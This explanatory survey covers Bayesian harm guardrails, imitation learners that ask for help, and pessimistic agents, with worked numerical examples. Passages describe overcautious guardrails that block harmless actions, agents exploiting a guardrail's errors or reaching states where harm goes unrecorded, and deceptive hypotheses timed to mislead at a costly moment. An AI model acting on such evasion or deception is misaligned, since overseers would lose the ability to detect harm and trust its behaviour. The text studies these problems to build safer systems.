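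The risks of separate actions also add up. If the guardrail permits T actions, each with a risk limit of at most C, the probability that any of them does harm is at most δ + TC. If δ is 1%, keeping this bound at or below 2% over a million actions requires C to be at most one in a hundred million.

The probability 1 − δ is taken over everything that might happen, including cases where the guardrail blocks every action. Suppose a strict guardrail lets the agent act in only 2% of deployments, and the truth has dropped out of the leading set in 1% of deployments. The theorem doesn't rule out that all of these failures occur in deployments where the agent acts, in which case half of the deployments where it acts would have no valid limit on the risk.

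Two later papers on causal reasoning examine similar rules. Both limit the probability that an action is taken and does harm, and both note that this does not limit the probability that an action does harm given that it is taken. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a check on actions proposed by language agents. It considers several candidate diagrams of what causes what, assumes that one of them is correct, and permits an action only if the lower confidence limit on its benefit is non-negative under every diagram. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) analyses a rule that permits an action only if every diagram still under consideration predicts a positive benefit.

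### An experiment with exploding slot machines

To test the guardrails, Bengio and his co-authors simulated a problem small enough for exact Bayesian calculations. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, as if playing ten slot machines. Each arm has a visible list of ten bits, drawn at random for each episode. Another list of ten bits is hidden, and an arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1. The actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a hypothesis, and all start with equal weight.

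The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a fixed level E, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set E to the best arm's mean reward, averaged over random episodes, so that seeking high rewards is dangerous. They compare this to a user whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

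The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. The first used the limit from the leading set, with various values of α. The second used the i.i.d. rule, although its assumptions do not hold here. The third, an averaging guardrail, used the harm probability from the Bayes mixture. The fourth, which the paper describes as cheating, used the true hypothesis and served as a baseline.

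The cheating guardrail, which knows the truth, did not prevent deaths when the threshold C was as high as 0.1, since an agent that always took a 10% risk would die in 93% of full-length episodes. With a low enough C, it brought deaths close to zero. The averaging guardrail had no deaths at small C and frequent deaths at larger C, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

When α was small, the leading-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at the larger values of C. The experiment's settings explain why. They give an E of about 4.1, so an arm is within a 10% risk limit only if its average reward is below about 2.8. At the first step, all 1,024 hypotheses have equal weight, and any α below 0.00001 keeps them all in the leading set. Under one of these hypotheses, the hidden list is all ones, so an arm's average reward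 is the number of ones in its visible list.

A typical arm has five ones, so the leading-set guardrail has to allow for an average reward of 5. It puts the chance of explosion at 81%, compared with 14% under the mixture. At C = 0.1, the leading-set guardrail allows only arms with two or fewer ones. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies, so the episode ends before the agent observes anything. The averaging guardrail would end fewer than 1% of episodes this way.

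If an episode continues, pessimistic hypotheses are removed from the set slowly, because each one stays until its total log loss exceeds the mixture's by more than 4.6 nats. When a false hypothesis is wrong by one point about an arm's average reward, each pull of that arm adds an average of half a nat to its log loss relative to the truth. The expected gap therefore can't reach 4.6 nats in fewer than nine pulls, and an episode has at most 25 steps.

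Raising α made the agent bolder. Reward increased at first, but at C = 0.1 it fell again for high α because the agent often died early. With moderate values of α, the leading-set guardrail performed roughly like the averaging one. In some settings it led to more deaths and less reward than averaging, and in others to fewer deaths and more reward. The i.i.d. rule was about as conservative as the leading set with a small α.

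The researchers also measured how often the limit was at least as high as the true harm probability, using an agent that chose arms uniformly and was never stopped. In this problem, the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative and so guarantees nothing when α is above 0.001. At larger α, the measured frequency was well above this bound.

That overall frequency is misleading because the good figure came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the limit was usually too low when α was large. One reason is that the leading set can omit the true hypothesis. At the first step, with α = 0.01 and equal weights, the set contains only 100 of the 1,024 hypotheses, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, so it omits the true one about 90% of the time.

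The experiment therefore confirms that the bound can be safe, but not that it can be useful at the same time. The agent did very little at the values of α that the theorem requires. It did more only at values the theorem does not cover, where the averaging guardrail performed about as well with much less computation.

### Overcaution and other open problems

The paper's first open problem is how to limit this overcaution. More data will not always help, because some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

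A hypothesis might agree with the truth about everything except that it predicts disaster if the agent opens a certain valve. The guardrail blocks the valve, so the agent never gets the evidence that would refute the hypothesis, and the hypothesis's weight relative to the truth never changes. If the truth is a 20-bit program, δ is 0.01, and the learner has enough data to give the truth nearly all of the weight, the leading set will still contain any such false alarm that takes up to 26 extra bits to write down. If the truth is more complex, α must be smaller, and the set will contain longer and stranger false alarms.

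The paper suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would provide evidence about actions that the agent may not try for itself.

Computing the posterior is another open problem, and approximating the leading set is even harder. The guardrail must also find the set's most pessimistic hypothesis for each action the agent proposes. The paper suggests training a neural network to propose such hypotheses, which would speed up the search but might miss the most pessimistic one.

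A complete hypothesis about the real world would be too large to handle. People usually judge a dangerous plan using partial accounts of what could go wrong, and the researchers want bounds that need only such partial explanations. They also want to define harm in ordinary language and represent the ambiguity as a probability distribution over precise interpretations. A definition of harm can still fail if harm occurs and the data do not record it.

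Finally, a neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, and the agent might learn to exploit them. An agent that searches many actions for one that passes the guardrail will tend to find those whose risk the network underestimates. This would undermine the main advantage of a bound that covers every action.

### From the worst case back to the average

The harm bound is part of Scientist AI, a programme to build a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the programme, argues that ignoring rival explanations of the data makes predictions overconfident and so increases the risk of harm.

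*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the programme further, but its guardrail averages over the posterior instead of using the most pessimistic leading hypothesis. A trained network estimates how much releasing a particular answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold.

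Measuring the change in odds makes the average more sensitive to rare disasters. In the ten-hypothesis example, if the risk without the action were 0.1%, the action would multiply the odds of disaster by more than 50, and a strict threshold would block it. Hypotheses with very little weight can still have almost no effect on the average. If one with a weight of 1 in 10,000 predicts a 50% chance of disaster and the rest predict 0.1%, the average odds rise by only about 5%, while a leading-set guardrail with α = 0.00001 would report a risk of 50%.

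The main theorem in the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might produce a network whose errors combine to cause serious harm. It bounds this probability by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised networks with similar training loss, and the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because such harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a network for the consequences of its predictions. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

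Their guarantee is also relative to the posterior, so it doesn't cover dangers that the posterior underestimates. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit behind the work, says that Scientist AI could monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions, but that the safety argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. The 2025 harm bound was meant to cover such mistakes when they come from a lack of data, so the newer theorem does not replace it.

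Even when each answer passes the guardrail, many small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, and all of them pass. If the effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 150, from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 70. The 2026 paper handles this problem with an extra assumption about the system's total effect.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique of the 2025 bound, accepts the mathematics but objects to its reliance on realizability. It argues that the theorem provides no weaker guarantee if the truth is missing from the class, and that checking whether the class contains an adequate model of the world amounts to the original safety problem.

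That second argument seems too strong, since developers need only a class broad enough to contain the truth and don't have to know which member is true. The class of all computer programs would suffice for any computable environment. But if the true program were one megabyte long, its prior weight would be around 2 to the power of minus 8 million, and α would have to be even smaller. The leading set would then include almost every false alarm that the data had not contradicted, and the guardrail would hardly ever let the agent act.

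## Can a Bayesian learner be trusted to ask for help when it should?

When a harm guardrail blocks an action, the agent learns nothing about whether the action was safe. If a competent person is available, the agent can pass the decision to them instead, which gives it a reasonable action and a new observation.

Cohen and colleagues designed their 2022 imitation learner around this option. It tries to imitate a human demonstrator, and each of its hypotheses is a complete account of how the demonstrator chooses actions, given everything that has happened so far. It needs no hypotheses about the environment, because it predicts only the demonstrator. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the environment restarts, so that a driving program, for example, would get a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, so their learner has to avoid irreversible mistakes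 while it learns.

### How the imitator decides

The imitator updates its posterior only on the demonstrator's own choices. It picks a leading set by the same rule as the harm guardrail, with the same parameter α, and gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the probability left over:

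P(imitator takes action a unaided) = lowest h(a) among the leading hypotheses h

θ = P(imitator asks) = 1 − the sum of these minimums over all actions.

Say the actions are left and right, and there are two leading hypotheses. One gives left probability 0.7 and right 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If the first hypothesis is true, the demonstrator goes right 30% of the time when asked, so the total probability of going right is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36.

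As long as the truth is in the leading set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action unaided than the demonstrator is to take it. If we include the steps on which the imitator asks for help, the probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero for the imitator too.

### What the theorems guarantee

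Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis about the demonstrator. Theorem 2 follows from the supermartingale argument behind the harm bound:

P(the truth is always in the leading set) ≥ 1 − α/w.

An imitator that always asked would also be perfectly safe, so the paper needs a limit on asking. Theorem 1 provides one. If |A| is the number of actions,

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

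The cube arises because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. If it saw every choice the demonstrator would make, the expected sum of the squared disagreement among leading hypotheses would be finite. It asks with probability θ, which adds the third factor of θ.

The sum of cubes can be finite even if the total number of queries is unlimited. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking. However, the proportion of steps on which it asks must shrink to zero.

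Theorem 5 is the safety result. Take some bad event that might happen within t steps. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator acted the whole time, and let s be the right side of Theorem 1. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the truth in the leading set throughout, is at most about

t² s / [ln(t² s / 27p)]³,

leaving out a small correction to the denominator. This goes to zero as p does, but very slowly, because p appears only inside a logarithm. Unlike Hutter's decision bound, the theorem doesn't require anyone to put a maximum on how bad an outcome can be.

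It does require a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator may react to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the earlier actions. A driver who takes over after an hour of inattention may drive worse than one who has been driving all along, which would violate the condition.

### Half a million models of a travel agent

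To illustrate the method, Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, the agent specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. With three clients and four features, there are 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits if some other setting of the four probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right one.

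The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each. It asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Requests arrive on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled about 96% of them without help.

By step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported hypothesis gave a certain combination of features a probability of 0.22 for one client. Other leading hypotheses gave it as little as 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11.

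With equal priors, Theorem 2 bounds the chance that the truth ever leaves the leading set at about 5 in a billion. Theorem 1 is much less informative. With 17 actions (16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing), its bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway, because there are that many steps and no probability exceeds one. Raising α to a hundredth of w would still give 99% confidence in Theorem 2, but would lower the bound in Theorem 1 only to about 3 × 10³¹.

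Theorem 5's limit depends on this number, so in the toy example it falls below 100% only if the bad event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly e to the power of minus 6 × 10¹⁹. A much simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Since 1 + θ is never more than 2, the imitator can at most double an event's probability at each step, and so can multiply it by at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ over the whole run. This limit is also useless in practice, but Theorem 5 would improve on it only in runs of more than 10⁵⁰ steps.

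A rough calculation comes much closer to the 487 queries than the theorem does. A false hypothesis leaves the leading set once it falls behind the truth by about ln(10¹⁴) ≈ 32 nats. If it is wrong about only one feature for one client, with 1/3 in place of 2/3, it falls behind by an average of 0.23 nats with each demonstration for that client. Removing such hypotheses therefore takes about 140 demonstrations per client, or 420 for all three. In this problem, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, whereas the bound grows with the cube of 1/α.

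Part of the gap comes from the proof. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. But the toy problem is also easy, because each of the travel agent's choices is evidence about a large share of the hypotheses, and no hypothesis matches the truth perfectly for 10,000 steps and then departs from it.

### A case where the learner must keep asking

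The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the paper, led to a long discussion of hypotheses that do behave this way, which the commenters call malign or treacherous. A large enough class of programs might include one that simulates an agent with its own goals. That agent could predict the demonstrator correctly to keep its posterior weight, then give a false prediction when that would serve its goals.

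One commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gave an example with N equally weighted, deterministic hypotheses and N decisions. On one unknown decision, all N − 1 false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis is wrong and the rest agree with the true one. So on every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and that hypothesis is wrong every time but one. Since the learner can't tell which decision is the exception, it has to ask nearly every time, making about N = 1/w queries, where w is the weight of each hypothesis.

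A majority vote would make only one mistake here, well within the logarithmic limit on a mixture's errors, but that mistake would be the catastrophe. The example also limits how far anyone could improve Theorem 1. For 531,441 equally weighted hypotheses, a bound that covers every possible class must allow for about 531,441 queries, which is more than the number of steps in the toy example. A better proof could lower the bound from 10⁵⁰ to about that number, but lowering it to 487 would require an assumption about the hypotheses.

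Christiano thought that the prior weight w of a correct model of a human might be below 2^(−10¹⁴), in which case making 1/w queries would be infeasible.

Another commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, sketched an algorithm in which the number of requests for help depends on how much weight the harmful hypotheses have. It assumes that the truth has a prior weight of at least δ and that the harmful hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε. All hypotheses are deterministic, each action is 0 or 1, and any learner that used only harmless hypotheses would be safe. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. At each step, it totals the prior weight of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or the other is zero, the learner takes the action with the larger total, and otherwise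 it asks for help.

The harmful hypotheses can change the difference between the totals by at most ε, so when the difference is larger than ε, the harmless hypotheses alone would have given the same answer. When the totals are close, the demonstrator's answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. This can happen roughly log(1/ε) times before the remaining weight falls to about ε. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight at least δ, so about ε/δ more queries are enough.

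If ε is 0.001 and δ is one in a million, the learner needs about 10 + 1,000 queries instead of a million.

Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the matter for deterministic humans. For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected ε²/δ² scaling, which would bring the figure back to a million in this example. He also saw a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a complete model of a person takes a trillion bits, a harmful model would only have to be 100 bits shorter to reach that ratio, a difference of one part in ten billion.

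Michael Cohen replied that the original example was "preposterous" as a picture of the real world. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth to have predicted something else. As long as this keeps happening, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The paper therefore suggests starting with a series of demonstrations. Twenty demonstrations multiply the truth's weight by about a million if each rules out half of the remaining weight, but barely change it if each rules out only one rival among many.

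Eventually only the hypotheses that can predict correctly remain, and Cohen accepted that the resources needed then depend on how much of the remaining weight is on harmful ones. He expected this to be manageable because a harmful hypothesis has to compute the right answer and also determine when to depart from it, so it should be more complicated than the part that computes the answer. Christiano objected that a part can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a short program might generate a long, detailed model of a person.

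They didn't resolve this, and the toy example can't help because it contains no harmful hypotheses. Christiano also pointed out that if safety with few queries depends on the rapid early phase, the theorem should include that phase. Cohen agreed, but feared that a formal version would only restate his informal argument as "Assumption 2".

### An agent that avoids anything unprecedented

An imitator is normally only as good as its demonstrator. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already applied the same kind of caution to an agent that pursues rewards and can outperform its mentor.

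This agent's hypotheses describe the environment. It takes the most probable ones, in order, until they cover a fraction β of the posterior weight, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor at random from its posteriors. It asks if the sampled mentor's expected reward in the sampled environment exceeds the worst-case expected reward of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin. It also asks if every plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

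Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it. The proof depends on a hypothesis that matches the truth exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, no data can count against this hypothesis without counting equally against the truth. While the agent still considers it, any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. If v is the prior weight of this hypothesis, the guarantee holds with probability at least

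1 − (1 − β)/v.

Nobody has to define the event in advance, but the class must contain the corresponding hypothesis. It does if it includes every environment that can be computed within some limit on time and memory, and if a program can detect the event within that limit.

Hypotheses of this kind were the false alarms that made the harm guardrail overcautious. Here they provide the safety by making the agent avoid disasters, but they also make it avoid harmless new events. If v is one in a billion, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999999. The agent will then very probably avoid any equally simple new event, however useful it might be, until the mentor has caused it.

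Even so, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and its probability of asking goes to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns twice the reward. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time. The theorems don't specify how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps, which are mistakes that no later action can repair. If one of two unmarked buttons destroys the laboratory, an agent can't safely learn which one by trying them.

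Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derived a regret bound for an agent that can ask for help to avoid traps. The agent knows that its environment is one of a finite number of Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, whereas in the environments Cohen and Hutter consider, it can depend on the entire past.

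### Asking for help without a posterior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use Bayesian inference. Instead of a prior, they assume that experience carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They define regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's.

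Their algorithm gives weights to many possible mentor policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it draws a policy at random according to the weights. It takes that policy's action only if the mentor has already taken the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test limits the risk from each mistake.

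Over T steps, with n numbers describing each situation, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million steps, the regret is 0.01 with 100,000 queries when n = 1, and about 0.5 with 720,000 queries when n = 10. The guarantee is therefore weak at any realistic T unless a few features capture everything relevant about a situation.

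Plaut and colleagues also prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm whose rate of asking goes to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. In their proof, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. The agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk of catastrophe, but over enough steps the probability of one approaches 1.

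This applies to Bayesian learners too. A more complicated mentor makes w smaller, which weakens the limit on how often the imitator asks for help. To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. This is also a realizability assumption, but only about the mentor's behaviour, not the whole environment.

They avoided Bayesian methods partly because the posterior is hard to compute, but their own algorithm also takes a lot of computation. It may need a separate weight for each of (41/ε)^d policies, where d measures the complexity of the class and ε is a precision that depends on the number of steps, T. For a million steps, n = 1 and d = 10, that is about 10⁵⁶ weights.

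*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The agent must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, and both its regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than the number of steps.

So an agent can have a guarantee about when it asks for help without being Bayesian. The imitation theorems and the pessimistic agent's safety result do need a posterior, because their proofs rely on the true hypothesis keeping some of its weight. But they don't need a measure of similarity between situations. This is useful when a small difference, such as one word in an instruction, can change which action is safe.

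## What if the true hypothesis is missing, or the data cannot single it out?

The proofs of the harm bound and the imitation theorems rely on the true hypothesis keeping some of its weight, so they don't apply if it had none to begin with. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the learner considers only a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the learner favours the fair coin by odds of about 1,260 to 1. Further tosses will make it surer of this false hypothesis.

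### The nearest hypothesis may be wrong about harm

The posterior favours the fair coin because that coin's KL divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats per toss, compared with 0.15 for the biased coin. With i.i.d. data, the posterior generally concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth if the prior gives enough weight to that hypothesis's close neighbours and the class is not too complex. Robert Berk studied this pattern in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for classes with infinitely many parameters. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which prior weight near the best hypothesis is not enough by itself to guarantee this concentration.

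Sometimes the nearest hypothesis is all a user needs. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a statistician who fits a curve and wrongly assumes bell-shaped errors can still recover the right curve. But KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts everything in the data, and harm may be a small part of the data, so the nearest hypothesis may still predict harm poorly.

Suppose a factory records whether a gauge reads high and whether someone gets hurt during each run of a machine. In truth, the gauge reads high in 50% of runs, and injuries occur in 1% of runs, independently of the gauge. The learner has two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is right about the gauge but puts the injury rate at 0.01%. Hypothesis B is right about injuries but puts the rate of high readings at 75%.

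A's divergence from the truth is 0.036 nats per run, and B's is 0.144. Underestimating a rare event a hundredfold adds little to A's divergence because the event seldom happens, while B's mistake about the gauge counts against it on every run. After 1,000 runs, B's log-likelihood is on average about 108 nats lower than A's, which corresponds to odds of more than 10⁴⁶ to 1 in favour of A. An averaging guardrail and a leading-set guardrail would then both estimate the risk at 0.01%, a hundred times too low. A learner that modelled only the injuries would have chosen B.

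*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* notes that its convergence result for i.i.d. data still holds if we replace the true hypothesis with the set of hypotheses closest to it. With the same replacement, the harm bound is at least as high as the closest hypothesis's estimate, which is 0.01% in this example.

The log-loss regret bound still holds when the true hypothesis is missing, because it does not assume that any hypothesis is true. The mixture's total loss exceeds A's by at most ln 2, but its estimate of the danger can still be a hundred times too low. Hutter's bound on the loss from decisions, the harm bound and the imitation theorems all average over data generated by a hypothesis in the class, so their proofs no longer apply.

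One forum critique held that the harm theorem offers no weaker guarantee when the truth is missing. We can derive one from the same supermartingale argument, though it decays over time. Let μ be the true process, now outside the class, and let h be a hypothesis that is right about harm and slightly wrong about something else. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

posterior of h ≥ δ × prior of h × h(x)/μ(x),

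where x is all the data so far. If h loses 0.01 nats per observation to the truth, the last factor is typically around 1/22,000 after 1,000 observations and 10⁻⁴³ after 10,000. To keep h in the leading set, the guardrail would have to lower α continually, and the set would fill up with false alarms. A near miss in the class is therefore useful for a while, but more data makes the guarantee worse.

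### When the posterior doesn't settle on the nearest hypothesis

Convergence to the nearest hypothesis can fail or take far longer than expected. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

Their learner predicts a number y from up to 50 inputs. It averages over models that use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on, and every model assumes the noise in y has the same variance everywhere. In the data, only the first four inputs matter. When the noise variance is constant, the Bayesian learner does very well. The researchers then replaced about half of the data with easy points, where y and all the inputs are zero, and doubled the noise variance at the other points to keep the overall variance of y unchanged.

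The four-input model still contains the right coefficients and is still the nearest to the true distribution in KL divergence. The easy points lie exactly on the line the learner should find. Yet the posterior moved towards models with many more inputs, predicted y badly, and underestimated its errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed even larger ones when the researchers allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. They suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, but they don't prove it. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that this kind of failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem.

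A single model's forecasts are equally wide everywhere. Models with different coefficients agree when all the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at those easy points and wide at the noisy ones. This gives the average a lower log loss than the best model in the class, even though it mixes models with wrong coefficients. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that ordinary Bayes is fine for someone who cares about log loss, but that its success there ruins its predictions of y.

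Their remedy is to learn more slowly from the data. They raise the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

new weight of h ∝ prior of h × (probability of the data under h)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. In the original coin example, two heads with η = 0.5 raise the weight of the biased coin to 0.64, the same as one head under Bayes' rule.

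The SafeBayes algorithm tries 25 values of the learning rate η, from 1 down to 1/256. Its main version selects the value for which single hypotheses drawn from the posterior would have best predicted each next observation. This penalises a posterior whose averaged prediction is good but whose individual hypotheses predict poorly. In experiments, SafeBayes did nearly as well as ordinary Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. Choosing η by Bayesian methods did not slow learning enough.

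An earlier theorem by Grünwald supports SafeBayes. It assumes that no two hypotheses differ by more than a fixed factor in the probability they give to any outcome, and that the prior puts enough weight near the best hypothesis. Under these assumptions, the posterior, averaged over all the steps so far, concentrates on the hypotheses nearest to the truth. In the factory example, though, the nearest hypothesis is A, so SafeBayes would still underestimate the injuries. Grünwald and van Ommen also acknowledge that they chose their data to cause problems, and that whether real data behave this way needs further study.

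### Harm that occurs and harm that is recorded

Even if the true hypothesis is in the class, the data may never distinguish it from a rival. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* discusses an example that matters for any system that learns about harm from reports. Under one hypothesis, the harm signal in the data is 1 when harm has occurred, while under a rival it is 1 when the recording system registers harm. The two hypotheses are otherwise identical.

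As long as the recording system works, both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the system misses a case of harm, the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the first hypothesis gives a missed case a probability of 1% and the rival gives it 100%. A single missed case then multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 100. In the theorem, the true hypothesis is the one that generates the data, which here are the system's records. The harm bound can therefore hold for recorded harm while people suffer harm that goes unrecorded.

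An agent may also learn to exploit the difference. If it can reach a state in which harm happens without being recorded, a guardrail that relies on the rival hypothesis will not stop it from going there.

The paper's partial answer uses the leading set, which very probably keeps both hypotheses until the recording system first fails, provided α is small enough. If the hypothesis about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, whenever it comes. This assurance ends once the recording system fails, and some failures will have nothing to do with the agent's actions. Another drawback of a low α is that a guardrail that keeps the hypothesis about real harm will also keep many others that fit the records equally well, such as one that predicts harm whenever a human observer would be confused.

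### Hypotheses that wait for a costly moment

The two hypotheses in the recording example disagree by accident. The worry in the *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* thread is about deceptive hypotheses, whose one false prediction is timed for a moment when the error would be harmful. Because they match the truth until then, no earlier data can correct a prior that favours them.

A prior that rewards short programs might well favor a deceptive hypothesis. To predict a learner's data, a program must describe the laws of the world and also specify where in that world the data appear. The second part, which the commenters call bridge rules, may take many bits. But if a world's inhabitants deliberately simulate learners that are about to make important decisions, a program describing that world can specify the location in few bits, because the inhabitants have already selected it.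 Kosoy agreed in the thread that this could make the deceptive hypothesis a very powerful explanation.

Cohen asked where the process would end, since if the truth usually loses to a deceptive program, a world generated by that program should lose to a second one, and so on. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that the first program wins by replacing a poor prior with a better one, and that there is no reason to expect the same gain twice. This suggests improving the prior directly.

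Kosoy sketched one way to do so. The prior would first draw a set of physical laws, with simpler laws more probable, and then pass their output through a large, randomly wired machine that stands in for the bridge rules. Since every hypothesis would get a large machine, the deceptive one would gain little from a short description of where the data is. Christiano found the general approach frightening, because any other flaw in the prior that the designer missed could be exploited. Kosoy thought most flaws would hurt the deceptive hypotheses as much as the true one. Neither had a proof, and the thread contains no experiment.

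The damage these hypotheses can do depends on the guardrail. If they hold nearly all the weight and predict no harm, an averaging guardrail will give almost no weight to the true hypothesis's warning. A leading-set guardrail will still detect the danger as long as the true hypothesis stays in the set. Another commenter feared that the deceptive hypotheses might all imitate the true one until it dropped out. Cohen answered that it will not drop out if α is low enough. Usefulness again suffers, since a deceptive hypothesis could block an action by predicting harm from it.

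### Inputs unlike the training data

The data can leave some cases undecided even when no hypothesis is scheming. The sceptic in the 2024 exchange held that a Bayesian learner's uncertainty in such cases depends on its prior, and that a learner with a neural-network prior would rely on the same false clues as an ensemble.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, tested Bayesian neural networks on inputs unlike the training data. They sampled network weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate method that takes hours on eight specialised processors even for small networks. For comparison, they trained single networks by gradient descent, which approximates the MAP estimate, and ensembles of ten such networks.

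The Bayesian networks matched or beat the others on ordinary test images, but often did much worse on distorted ones. In an earlier study that the paper cites, a larger Bayesian network beat a single trained network by 5 percentage points on ordinary photographs. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 44% and the single network's was 69%. In the new experiments with handwritten digits, adding fog or extra brightness reduced the accuracy of one kind of Bayesian network to the level of random guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

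The explanation is simple for the corner pixels, which are black in every training image of a digit. In the first layer, the network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight. If the brightness is always zero, the weight never affects a prediction, so the data provide no information about it and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each network in the Bayesian average therefore has random weights for those pixels. If noise then raises 100 of them to a brightness of 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, the input to every neuron in the next layer shifts by a random amount of about 1.

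The MAP estimate sets those weights to zero, where the prior is highest, so the pixels don't affect its predictions. The same is true of every member of the ensemble, because training includes a penalty that shrinks unused weights. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. They tested this by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training data varied least, which affected the Bayesian network but had little effect on the single network.

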